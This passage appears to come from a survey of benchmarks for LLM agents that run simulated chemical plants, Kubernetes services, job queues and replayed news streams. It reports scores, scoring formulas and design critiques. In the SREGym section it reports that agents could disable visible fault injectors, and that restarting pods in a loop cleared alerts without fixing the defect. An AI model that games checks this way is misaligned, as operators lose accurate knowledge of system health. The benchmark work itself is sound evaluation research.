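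*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for grading a model's action separately from its diagnosis, because a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling and then act on a suspect measurement or exceed its authority. Failing one rule disqualifies an action, however good it is otherwise, and "hold", "verify" and "escalate" are valid answers when the evidence is poor. The paper warns that passing does not certify that an action is safe. In a separate test by Vyas and Mercangöz, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals written to be inadmissible.

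### Plant stops and dollars

Each of the 20 scenarios has one to three faults. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each scenario with no agent to see when the plant would stop, then made the faults last at least ten minutes beyond that point so that an agent can't succeed just by waiting. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a stop. The table gives the number of stops with each model and check.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
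|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules plus projection | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

In the four right-hand columns, the agent decides once per fault episode, and again only if a new top-priority alarm sounds or another pump fails. GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B had 5 to 8 stops in these columns with a check and 7 without one, so most of the drop from 18 stops came from having an agent rather than from the checks.

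Checks appear to have mattered more in the first column, where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. One scenario restricts the hydrogen vent. The unchecked agent and the one with a judge kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure target. Both got past minute 178, when the plant would have stopped by itself, but they emptied the reflux drum about an hour later, after the vent had recovered. (The two schedules also differ in how the software diagnoses faults and words its rejections, so the number of decisions may not explain the whole difference.)

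Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, gained most from the fixed rules. In the four scenarios where a single pump fails, it did nothing when unchecked, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Under the rules, the agent must fill in a structured record and is told what is missing. This may have guided a weak model to a usable command, and apparently the gain did not come from blocking bad actions. The judge, by contrast, made Llama's results worse, perhaps because a model reviewing its own proposals is likely to repeat its errors.

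Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance. The section "What runs cost and how many are needed" covers how many runs it takes to bound the rate of a rare failure.

They also score each run in dollars, as product sales minus the cost of feed and heating, adjusted for the liquid left in the vessels, with $20,000 deducted per stop. Over all 20 scenarios, a fault-free plant earns $34,202 and the faulty plant with no agent loses $364,878, a difference of about $399,000. With the three stronger models and the later schedule, agents with a check recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of this. Stop charges make up $360,000 of the difference, so the dollar score mostly reflects the number of stops and depends on the assumed charge for each one.

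Even so, a dollar score can capture losses that a count of stops misses. Alhazmi's main model had no stops, but in the runs with dangerous faults it fed the reactor about 19% less than the expert-designed controller did.

### Faults that no single action could fix

Grouping the 20 scenarios by their main fault explains why so many results in the table are 7:

| Main fault | Scenarios | Minute of stop with no agent | What helps |
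|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | 8 | 17–81 | Start the standby pump |
| Restricted vent or false pressure reading | 3 | 177–198 | A steady adjustment that suits both reactor and column |
| Leak in the reflux drum | 3 | 46–47 | Reduce the reflux |
| Loss of condenser cooling | 4 | 19–23 | No single permitted action |
| Stuck heater or restricted reactor outlet | 2 | No stop | Nothing needed to avoid a stop |

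Most agents failed in the seven scenarios with a leak or a loss of cooling. Many of the other scenarios only require starting a standby pump, which a fixed program could do whenever a pump fails. OperAItor has no such rule-based baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 18 stops required a language model.

The cooling failures are different because the equipment can't provide enough cooling. For a given temperature difference, the heat a condenser removes is proportional to the valve opening multiplied by the condenser's effectiveness. Normally the valve is about 60% open and the effectiveness is 1, which gives about 0.6. The fault cuts the effectiveness to 0.2, so even a fully open valve gives only 0.2, about a third of the usual cooling. As a result, less vapour condenses, the column's pressure tends to rise and the drum empties.

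Vyas and Mercangöz checked this by trying candidate actions one at a time in the simulator: starting standby pumps, changing the feed, releasing gas, emergency cooling, and changing the column's temperature targets. In the four cooling scenarios, no single action kept the plant within its safe limits for the projected 30 minutes. The agents could also combine or sequence actions, which might still work.

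In the best result, 5 stops, the agent prevented 13 of 18, or 72%. If the four cooling failures really cannot be prevented, it prevented 13 of a possible 14, or 93%. An operator who recognised such a failure would be right to call for an orderly shutdown, which is an acceptable answer under Misra and colleagues' rules. OperAItor's agents have no command for this, and every stop counts the same and costs $20,000, whatever led to it.

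Alhazmi avoided the problem by using only dangerous faults that the expert-designed controller survives, so any trip is the agent's failure. The drawback is that the test could not distinguish the four model set-ups, which each succeeded in 37 to 39 of the 39 runs, at costs from $0.07 to $2.32 a run.

### Conventional controllers as rivals

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, gives the older methods a proper chance. The plant is a standard model of a distillation column with 82 state variables. The operator wants 99% purity at the top and only 1% of the lighter substance at the bottom, and the two are coupled, so a correction at one end disturbs the other. Four arrangements face the same conditions:

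- PID control, in which simple loops set each flow from the current error, its running total and its rate of change.
- Model predictive control (MPC), which uses a linear model of the column to plan the next moves.
- A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sets new purity targets for the MPC every five minutes.
- The same agent with a check that simulates each proposal 30 minutes ahead against nine limits.

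Error is the deviation from the desired purities, added up over an hour. When the column started far from its targets, the unchecked agent's error was about 36% of the error with MPC alone (comparing the 95th percentile of runs). When the column started on target and the feed then changed, the agent's error was about ten times that of MPC alone. The MPC could handle the disturbance by itself, and the agent increased the error by moving the targets. When placed on top of plain PID control, the agent did worse than PID alone under all four disturbances.

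The agent's win is less certain than its loss. About half of its runs from a distant start failed to finish, so the 36% may mainly reflect the easier cases. Rosenthal also didn't test a nonlinear MPC, which might have closed the gap.

Part of the agent's trouble came from the prompt, which asked it to minimise the error without making clear that the operator's targets were fixed. In 6 of 10 runs at one operating point, the agent took the column's drifting purity as its new target. In one case, the bottom product, which should have contained 1% of the lighter substance, rose towards 69%. Adding one instruction reduced the number of such runs to zero.

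The simulation check limited the damage but couldn't undo it. Each early step away from the target looked safe over 30 minutes. When the check did block a proposal, it fell back on the last accepted target, which had already drifted.

It also blocked many harmless actions. Of its 590 blocks, 534 occurred because the desired purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit, and the controller tended to settle slightly above it. At one operating point where the unchecked agent behaved well, this ended all 50 runs at the first decision. Still, 318 of the 590 blocks replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target. The number of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is.

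### Perfect copies and paused clocks

OperAItor's digital twin uses the same equations as the simulated plant and starts from its exact state, so errors in its 30-minute forecasts can come only from events that haven't happened yet. Engineers at a real plant would have to estimate the state from noisy sensors and use an imperfect model. Despite this advantage, the twin had fewer stops than the fixed rules in only one of the table's five columns.

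The plant is hypothetical. Industry normally makes acetone this way in the gas phase, at much higher temperatures. Vyas and Mercangöz altered the reaction rate so that the reaction runs in liquid at about 63 °C, and they chose the danger limits and prices themselves. Their automated tests confirm properties such as conservation of mass, but not that the simulator matches any factory. Comparisons between agents on this plant are still fair, but the stopping times and dollar amounts don't carry over to a real acetone plant.

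The simulator's clock also stops while the agent thinks. Qwen3 8B with rules and projection took an average of 6.6 minutes per decision, and the failure of the reflux pump stops the plant 6.9 minutes after it begins. Since the monitor needed about two minutes to confirm that fault in a separate test, an average decision would have come too late on a running plant. Alhazmi's simulator does apply each action after a delay, about three minutes in one example. (Tests in which the world moves while the agent thinks come up again in "Recorded data replayed on a clock".)

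In an earlier experiment, described in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had language models hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Results on the hardware were hard to repeat, so they built a simulated copy and paused it for a fixed 30 seconds of planning, which can hide the effect of planning time on control. PID control beat every model they tried, all of which are now old. In simulation, PID's average error was 0.21 degrees, against 0.62 for GPT-3.5, the best of the models. On the hardware, their average errors were 0.76 and 1.03 degrees.

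GPT-3.5 also took longer to reach a decision when controlling the hardware, averaging 34 seconds compared with 12 in simulation. The real heaters stayed on while the model worked, so the temperatures had changed by the time it revised a rejected answer, and it often needed further attempts.

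## Real software with injected faults

Engineers simulate a distillation column because a spare one would cost too much to build, but software costs little to copy, so testers can use the real program. For example, a tester can install a second copy of an online shop, send it scripted customers and have an agent operate it. If the agent restarts the wrong program, orders fail as they would in a live shop, but no real customers are affected.

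The tester then breaks the copy on purpose, which is called fault injection. The tester knows exactly which setting or line of code is at fault, so they can check the agent's diagnosis against it. This is harder with a real outage, because engineers may never agree on what caused it. After each test, the tester deletes the copy and starts again from a clean one.

### Keeping a service running

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services available. A large service usually consists of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. An online shop, for example, might have separate microservices for the cart, payments and catalogue. Kubernetes, a widely used control system, runs microservices in units called pods, spreads the pods over several machines and restarts any that crash. Engineers watch metrics (such as error rates), logs from each program,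 and traces that follow a customer's request from program to program. When a metric crosses a limit, the monitoring software raises an alert.

Symptoms often appear far from the cause. In a case study from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the inventory program refused connections, which caused errors in the cart program and then on the shop's front end. Restarting the front end would not have fixed the problem. The usual remedies are to roll a program back to its previous version, correct a setting, run more copies or patch the code, and most of them do harm if applied to the wrong program.

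### One incident at a time

The first testbeds for LLM agents presented a single incident in an otherwise healthy system. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) deploys a microservice application, generates traffic, injects a fault and lets the agent investigate. Two early agents scored 56% and 59%. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes 42 reliability scenarios based on incidents in IBM's own online products. Agents resolved 13.8% of these scenarios.

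Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that both designs let agents cheat. The fault injectors ran as identifiable pods that an agent could find and disable. In 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, restarting pods in a loop cleared the alert without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues also object to tools that inject symptoms, such as dropped network packets, because an agent can stop the symptoms only by switching off the tool. SREGym injects defects that an agent can repair, such as a wrong port number or faulty code, and hides the injection machinery.

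Some of its 90 problems involve failures that sustain themselves. In one, the programs behind a hotel-booking service wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. The service handles 3,000 requests a second until a brief shortage of processor time slows the replies. Calls then time out and the programs repeat them, which could turn 3,000 requests into around 90,000 calls. The repeated calls keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends, even though there is no crashed program for an agent to find.

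On SREGym, Anthropic's Claude Code had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%, and Stratus, an agent designed for site reliability engineering, had the best repair rate, 78.5%. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model. Claude Code also had the highest rate of diagnosing and repairing the fault in the same run, 60.7%. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, such as pods that crash and recover by themselves, every agent's diagnosis rate fell. Agents tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly was the cause.

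Unfamiliar kinds of failure were even harder. Claude Code's combined rate was 28.2% on the 13 problems that had no counterpart in AIOpsLab or ITBench, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from those testbeds. With disturbances added, its rate on the 13 rose to 48.7%, which suggests that 13 problems are too few for a precise figure. When a disk returned intermittent read errors, the agents blamed the application's error handling, and none examined the disk.

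These rates also depend on what counts as a repair. SREGym's check requires that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps traffic flowing for three minutes after the agent has finished, and restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again to see whether the fix holds. It also fails any repair that loses protected data or touches anything outside the task's scope, so an agent can't clear a backlog by deleting the queue. The best of its ten agent set-ups solved 64.3% of 20 tasks, most of them built on business software that companies can use. People may still be much better at safe repair. Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark on which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

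### Sixty faults in an hour

In most of these tests, the agent is told there is an incident and can stop once it has dealt with it. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead runs a live service for a nominal 90 minutes and has to notice problems in a stream of alerts. Faults overlap, so several may explain the same alert.

The testbed uses three applications: Online Boutique with 11 services, Astronomy Shop with 20 and Train Ticket with 41. Its 700 faults consist of 224 code bugs, 203 configuration bugs and 273 disruptions such as a deleted permission or an overloaded processor. Many of the bugs arrive as ordinary-looking software updates. One adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects everything under a dollar. The faulty patches pass the service's own tests and go out through the normal release process, so an agent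 can undo the update or write a fix, as an engineer would.

A seed fixes which faults occur, where and in what order. About 60 arrive in the first hour, and the arrival rate quadruples over that time. If it rises steadily, a new fault appears about every two and a half minutes at the start and every 38 seconds at the end. The testbed removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. On average about six are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. No new faults arrive in the last 30 minutes. Tian and colleagues chose this load to stress agents and don't present it as a typical hour.

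The harness calls the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work. Each call starts the agent as a new process, with the full alert history and any files it saved earlier. The agent has 19 tools for reading telemetry and source code, reporting incidents, and restarting, reconfiguring or patching programs. Because a faulty update can take minutes to deploy, the fault schedule follows the number of calls, not the wall clock. Every agent therefore gets the same number of calls and faces the same faults in the same order, though a run may last longer than 90 minutes.

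The testbed records every fault, alert, tool call and repair in a sealed file, along with the service customers received. A program then scores the file without using a language model. Anyone can recompute the score from the file, even though a second live run would not be identical.

### Scoring a run

For each injected fault f, the scoring program answers three yes-or-no questions, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

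- a: did the agent report an incident containing at least one alert that this fault caused? Each reported incident can match only one fault, so lumping all the alerts together earns credit for one fault at most.
- b: did the agent name exactly the right service and the right faulty item, such as a particular setting?
- c: did the agent's own action fix the fault before the testbed removed it, and did the fix last?

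With n faults in the run, the score is

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/n) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

where d is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. The products enforce an order, so locating a fault earns nothing unless the agent has also grouped its alerts. Here is an invented run with four faults:

| Fault | Alerts grouped (a) | Located (b) | Repaired (c) | Credit |
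|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty price check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong port | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Memory leak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bad password | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 2, so the score is 100 × 2/4 = 50, or 25 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation. An agent could also earn 33.3 by grouping every fault's alerts correctly without ever acting on the system.

Two other measures look at harm. Intervention risk is the share of actions that went beyond the reported incident or broke a rule:

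risk = (actions outside the affected services + forbidden attempts) / (actions carried out + forbidden attempts)

If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them on unaffected services, and attempts one forbidden operation, its risk is 3/11, or 27%.

Service degradation adds up the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. If e is the share that fail, ℓ the share that are slow and q the number of requests per second, then

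D = ∫ min(1, e + ℓ) × q dt

If 10 requests arrive each second and a fifth of them go wrong for one minute, D is 120. The testbed divides D from the agent's run by D from a no-action run with the same application and seed. A result of 50% means the agent halved the damage, and one above 100% means customers would have been better off without the agent.

### Plenty of reports, few repairs

Tian and colleagues tested Runbook, a rule-based baseline, and nine other methods. They ran each of the nine with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes 19 combinations in total. The table shows a selection, with results averaged over one run on each application.

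| Method | Alerts grouped | Located | Repaired | Degradation (no action = 100%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 92.8% | 25.6 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
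| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

Runbook opens an incident for each program named in an alert and looks up a fixed response, such as a rollback when errors rise or a restart when a pod fails. It had the highest repair rate and beat every combination except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5.

Fixed rules also explain much of Keep-agent's lead. An open-source alert manager groups the alerts, and the model then diagnoses them and plans repairs in one call. RAG uses the same prompt, telemetry and plan format but leaves the grouping to the model. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent scored 41.3 and RAG 23.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they scored 31.3 and 8.2. This is about the cleanest comparison in the experiment, and it suggests that alerts should be grouped by simple rules, where those are sufficient, rather than by a language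 model.

Hardly any of the points came from repairs. Keep-agent earned about 26 of its 41.3 points for grouping alerts and nearly all the rest for locating faults. Eleven of the 19 combinations repaired nothing. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times in six runs.

As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more but didn't act more often. ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, went from about 4 incident reports per call to more than 35, while its actions stayed rare. When agents acted, they usually chose the right program but the wrong remedy. Of the 46 actions ReAct took with Kimi K2.5, 44 targeted faults that were never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified the program that had received a bad update, but tried three other fixes that failed before rolling back the update. The testbed removed the fault two minutes later, before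 the rollback could take effect.

In seven of the 19 combinations, degradation was above 100%. RAG with Kimi K2.5 was worst at 150.5%, and nearly half of its 68 actions were on programs with no active fault. Smaller differences are less reliable. ORBIT never changed anything in the system, so its degradation should have been exactly 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 took only five actions in three runs and reached 124.3%. Tian and colleagues made only one no-action recording for each comparison, so it's hard to tell whether one of those five actions did a lot of damage or the measure varies by more than 20 points from run to run.

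No agent attempted a forbidden operation. ReAct had the highest intervention risk, at 21.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Why the scores are so far below SREGym's

Weaker models account for some of the gap between a repair rate of 78.5% on SREGym and at most 2.4% on SRE-Marathon. For SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which was the most capable model available, to keep a run below $8, arguing that a real operations team has to process large volumes of alerts every day. But Clark and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5 on SREGym, where it repaired 40.4% of single incidents with Stratus. No method using it repaired more than 2.3% on SRE-Marathon. The harnesses and checks differ, but the choice of model can't explain most of a drop that large.

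Time limits probably explain much of the difference between results on SREGym and SRE-Marathon. SREGym allows 30 minutes per problem, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 took almost 13 minutes on average to finish a repair, counting runs that timed out. In SRE-Marathon, no fault lasts more than 12 minutes, and an agent gets between two and six calls before the fault disappears. Real faults don't usually disappear on a schedule. An agent that would have fixed a problem after 15 minutes scores zero, the same as one that would never have fixed it.

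Tian and colleagues did run ReAct with fewer faults:

| Faults in the run | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

Overlapping faults may have overwhelmed the agent, but it also had much longer to repair each fault in the short runs, where every fault stayed until the end. The hardware set-up, software version, seeds and interval between calls differed too, and Tian and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a controlled test of load. A run with 60 faults that persist until they are fixed would help to separate the two explanations.

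The seed matters as well. On Astronomy Shop, ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three different schedules. All the methods in the main table faced the same schedules, but each ran only once per application. ("What runs cost and how many are needed" deals with the price of repeating such runs.)

Models may get better at locating faults sooner than at repairing them. Bi and colleagues gave newer models recorded telemetry from 90 incidents and asked for the faulty component. With three simple harnesses, the stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, ranked the right component first in 74% to 87% of cases. This test is easier than SRE-Marathon's because each case contains one fault and the agent is given its approximate time. It also doesn't test repair.

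### Incidents frozen for replay

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that live systems are a poor way to compare agents. The same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, depending on traffic and on what else the machines are doing, so a difference between two agents' results may not be due to the agents. Every live run also needs a clean installation, a warm-up and a check that the fault has taken effect.

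Their alternative still begins with a real failure, in which they inject a fault into a running Kubernetes system and confirm that it produces the expected symptoms. They then run 12 diagnostic tools on everything an agent might reasonably inspect and store the outputs. For Train Ticket, they store an average of 1,708 outputs per incident, in less than 9 megabytes. An agent later chooses its own queries and receives the stored outputs. Queries outside the collection return an error or an empty result. The benchmark has 754 incidents of 57 types.

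Freezing an incident lets a tester change one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues kept the model GLM-5.1 fixed and changed only the harness. On Online Boutique, a plain ReAct loop found the right component and fault type in 81% of cases, and the coding harness Codex did so in 86%. Codex also gathered the full supporting evidence in 83% of cases, against 68% for ReAct, but used more than twice as many tokens. In a live test, a five-point difference in accuracy could easily have come from faults that differed between runs.

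The stored answers also make it practical to grade the investigation. For every incident, Wang and colleagues list the facts that would establish the cause, and they allow for different ways of finding each fact. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without enough evidence in 33.1% of Online Boutique cases. In one case, an agent saw response times rise from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly reported an artificial delay in the code, but it never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause. A test that grades only the answer gives full marks to a lucky guess like this, which on a live service could lead an engineer to change the wrong thing.

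The snapshot leaves out the agent's effect on the system. In the notation used earlier, the state xₜ never becomes xₜ₊₁. The agent's queries determine what it sees next, but it can't restart anything, make matters worse or learn from a failed fix that its diagnosis was wrong. Clark and colleagues argue that this omits the skills a benchmark should measure, and their results support them. On SREGym, agents that began with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the disturbances, often because they saw that the problem persisted and tried something else. Conversely, Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.

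A snapshot is therefore better for comparing how well agents diagnose faults, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to let an agent make changes. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) applies the same principle to deployment, holding that an agent should gain authority only after tests at that level of authority show that it restores service with acceptable side effects.

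### A queue of jobs on one machine

Software can also keep an agent busy without breaking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench around a stream of ordinary jobs, such as compiling a program, processing data or fixing a bug, that arrive while the agent is still working on earlier ones. All the jobs share four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. The agent decides when to accept a job, whether to hand it to a sub-agent and how many to run at once. The jobs come mostly from existing benchmarks of command-line work. (Changes to the tools and rules of such tasks are a matter for "How agents behave when conditions change".)

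Each system also does the same jobs one at a time, with the whole machine to itself. The difference between the two results estimates how much the system loses by managing a workload. With ten jobs arriving over 20 minutes, GLM-5.3 fell from 74.9% to 53.9%, while Kimi-K3 fell only from 74.3% to 68.1%. With 20 jobs over an hour, all five systems lost between 13 and 23 points. Most of that loss came from jobs the agent never accepted, hadn't finished at the time limit or completed only after exceeding the memory allowance. The isolated runs had more computing resources in total, so part of the loss comes from sharing the machine rather than from how the agent managed the jobs.

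Zhu and colleagues then varied how GLM-5.3 organised its work:

| Policy | Success with 10 jobs | Success with 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One job at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Agent decides | 53.9% | 44.4% |
| Agent decides, with added advice | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| Always two jobs at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% |

Working on one job at a time left 73% of the jobs in the larger workload unaccepted. But a fixed limit of two jobs, which requires no reasoning, came within four points of the best policy in both columns. Advice about managing resources led the agent to accept more jobs in the larger workload but complete fewer of them successfully. Under every policy, median processor use was below 30% while jobs waited, so a better manager would have had room to improve on these results.

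The jobs have no deadlines or priorities and don't depend on one another, and the agent must take them in order of arrival. The test therefore doesn't cover deciding what to do first, which matters a great deal during an outage. Even without that decision, behaviour could be erratic. Given the same 30 jobs three times, Kimi-K3 completed 30, then 6, then 30. In the run where it completed 6, it worked on one job at a time.

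## Recorded data replayed on a clock

An incident in Cloud-OpsBench does not change while the agent examines it. Testers can also replay a longer record, showing the agent each news story, price or message only when a simulated clock reaches the time it originally appeared. Because the events really happened, testers don't have to invent a demand curve or decide how often suppliers go bankrupt. The clock can skip the time the agent spends waiting, so weeks of events take only hours to run. Every agent also faces the same history, unlike agents run live in different months.

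Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 in *FutureSim* and asked agents to forecast 330 events. The best agent's top answer was right 25% of the time. They chose forecasting partly because a forecast doesn't change the event, so the record stays valid whatever the agent predicts. In the notation used earlier, the record supplies ξ.

### Keeping the future hidden

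A replay is a valid test only if the agent can't look up what happened next. Goel and colleagues found faults in the date filters of online search services such as Brave, so they gave agents an offline archive of 7.36 million articles. The archive keeps each page as it was when collected. The agents have no web access and can open only the folders dated up to the current simulated day.

The model may also remember the events from its training, so testers use data from after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only data from after 1 March 2026, later than the known cutoffs of the eight models tested. Newer models' training data may include these events, so Jin, Li and colleagues also released their data collection scripts so that others can build a newer edition.

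### Eight tasks over simulated weeks

ReLiveGym replays news, Reddit posts, company filings and prices, including prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet roughly reflects its probability. It has eight tasks:

| Task | Simulated time | What the agent does | When it earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news detection | 4 weeks | Predicts sudden price moves in eight prediction markets | Alert in place within the 24 hours before the move |
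| Forecast portfolio | 31 days | Keeps probabilities for 60 questions up to date | Error averaged over the time each question is open |
| Resolution detection | 45 days | Reports when events have settled a question | Credit fades with distance from the true moment |
| Popularity prediction | 30 days | Picks Reddit posts that will get 50 comments in a day | Credit falls to zero over six hours |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Lists ten popular posts from the day before | Once a day |
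| Market price check | 14 days | Reports the prices of three assets | Every hour |
| Web filing tracking | 2 months | Enters company filings in a web form | Before the stock exchange next opens |
| Web broker operations | 14 days | Protects a trading account against losses | Within two or four hours of each event |

In most of these tasks, the same answer can earn a lot of credit or none, depending on when the agent gives it. In resolution detection, a correct claim made h hours early earns e^(−h/12) of full credit, and one made h hours late earns e^(−h/48). A claim 12 hours early earns 37% and one 12 hours late earns 78%, so the scoring favors waiting for confirmation. Popularity prediction favors early answers instead, with a credit of 1 − h/6 for a recommendation made h hours after the post appears. Only 3% to 4% of posts reach 50 comments, and watching the discussion for three hours makes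 the choice easier but halves the credit.

Each run also has a spending limit. The agent gets a summary of its remaining money every simulated day, and the run ends when the money is gone. In popularity prediction, Claude Haiku 4.5 with one set-up completed an average of only 23% of the month. Jin and colleagues left out stronger models where a cheaper model from the same family had already used up $20 in a single run, so their results are for inexpensive models.

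### Deciding when to wake

Calling a model every minute for a month would be very expensive, so something has to decide when it runs next. Jin and colleagues call this the trigger mechanism and compare three:

- Sleep: the agent names a length of time, and the clock jumps ahead.
- Watcher: the agent writes a program that, for example, checks the headlines every 30 minutes and calls the model only when one matches.
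- Scheduled jobs: a fixed timetable wakes the agent, which can add further wake-up times of its own.

An agent can arrange to wake at any moment with any of them, but the results differed widely. The table shows selected scores out of 100, with the standard deviation between repeated runs. The forecasting score can fall below zero.

| Task and model | Sleep | Watcher | Scheduled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
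| Breakout news, GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.2 ± 0.7 | 15.5 ± 0.8 | 14.7 ± 1.2 |
| Forecasts, GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.0 ± 8.2 | 31.7 ± 12.2 | 7.0 ± 24.1 |
| Price check, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.0 ± 34.3 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 37.1 ± 27.9 |
| Web filings, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.0 ± 10.3 | 76.2 ± 13.7 | 61.4 ± 23.1 |
| Broker operations, GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.2 ± 12.0 | 49.4 ± 40.5 | 68.3 ± 6.9 |
| Broker operations, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 39.6 ± 46.3 | 77.4 ± 30.8 | 85.1 ± 7.1 |

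The watcher suits the price check because the agent can write a program that fetches and reports the prices, then leave it running. GPT-5.6 Terra did this, in effect writing its own rule-based program, and scored 100%. Two weeks of hourly reports cost $0.23 in model fees.

Waking more often could hurt performance. In the forecasting task, agents on scheduled jobs woke most often and kept pushing their probabilities towards 0 or 100%, which left them with many confident mistakes. Always answering 20%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", would score zero in this task. Four of the eight models averaged below zero with every trigger, although nobody could have known the 20% in advance.

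With the sleep trigger, agents sometimes skipped whole days of the two browser tasks. In one daily-digest run, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

Scheduled jobs protect against oversleeping partly because Jin and colleagues chose the basic timetable for each task, such as every six hours for breakout news, and the agent couldn't remove it. An agent with the sleep tool had to work out a sensible interval itself. A company that already knows how often a job needs doing can set the timetable, so the sleep results matter most where nobody knows this in advance.

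### The same month, different results

Jin and colleagues also estimated the sources of variation in score, using the five strongest models on each task. Differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same trigger were the largest source on all eight tasks. The choice of model accounted for 44% of the variation in resolution detection, and the choice of trigger accounted for 31% in each of the two browser tasks. In popularity prediction, 38% came from the particular pairing of model and trigger, so no single trigger was best for every model.

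Since every run replays the same events, this variation comes from the agents. Some of it is luck with individual alerts, which a longer test would average out. The rest comes from habits that an agent adopts early and keeps. In popularity prediction, one run of Qwen3.7-plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. Credit for a post runs out after six hours, so the agent that woke every 12 hours could earn nothing from posts made in the first half of each 12-hour interval.

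One remedy is to start three copies of the agent and, each day, accept only the answers of the copy that has done best so far. This raised the average score in popularity prediction for both models tested with all three triggers, and cost about 1.6 times as much. It didn't consistently help with breakout news, where bad early habits weren't the main problem. Jin and colleagues ran each combination only three to six times and don't rank individual pairs of model and trigger. (How many runs such a ranking would need is a matter for "What runs cost and how many are needed".)

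### Whether the world waits

ReLiveGym's clock moves only when the agent waits, so thinking takes no simulated time. Jin and colleagues consider this acceptable because their agents act rarely over several weeks. A few minutes of thought make little difference to a daily digest, but they can matter in breakout news detection. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra arranged to wake at 13:40 on 6 March for the US employment report. It predicted a fall in the price of a bet on no US interest rate cuts in 2026, and at 13:41 the price began to drop from 19 cents to 11. If the clock had kept running while the agent worked, reading the news and writing the alert could easily have used up that minute.

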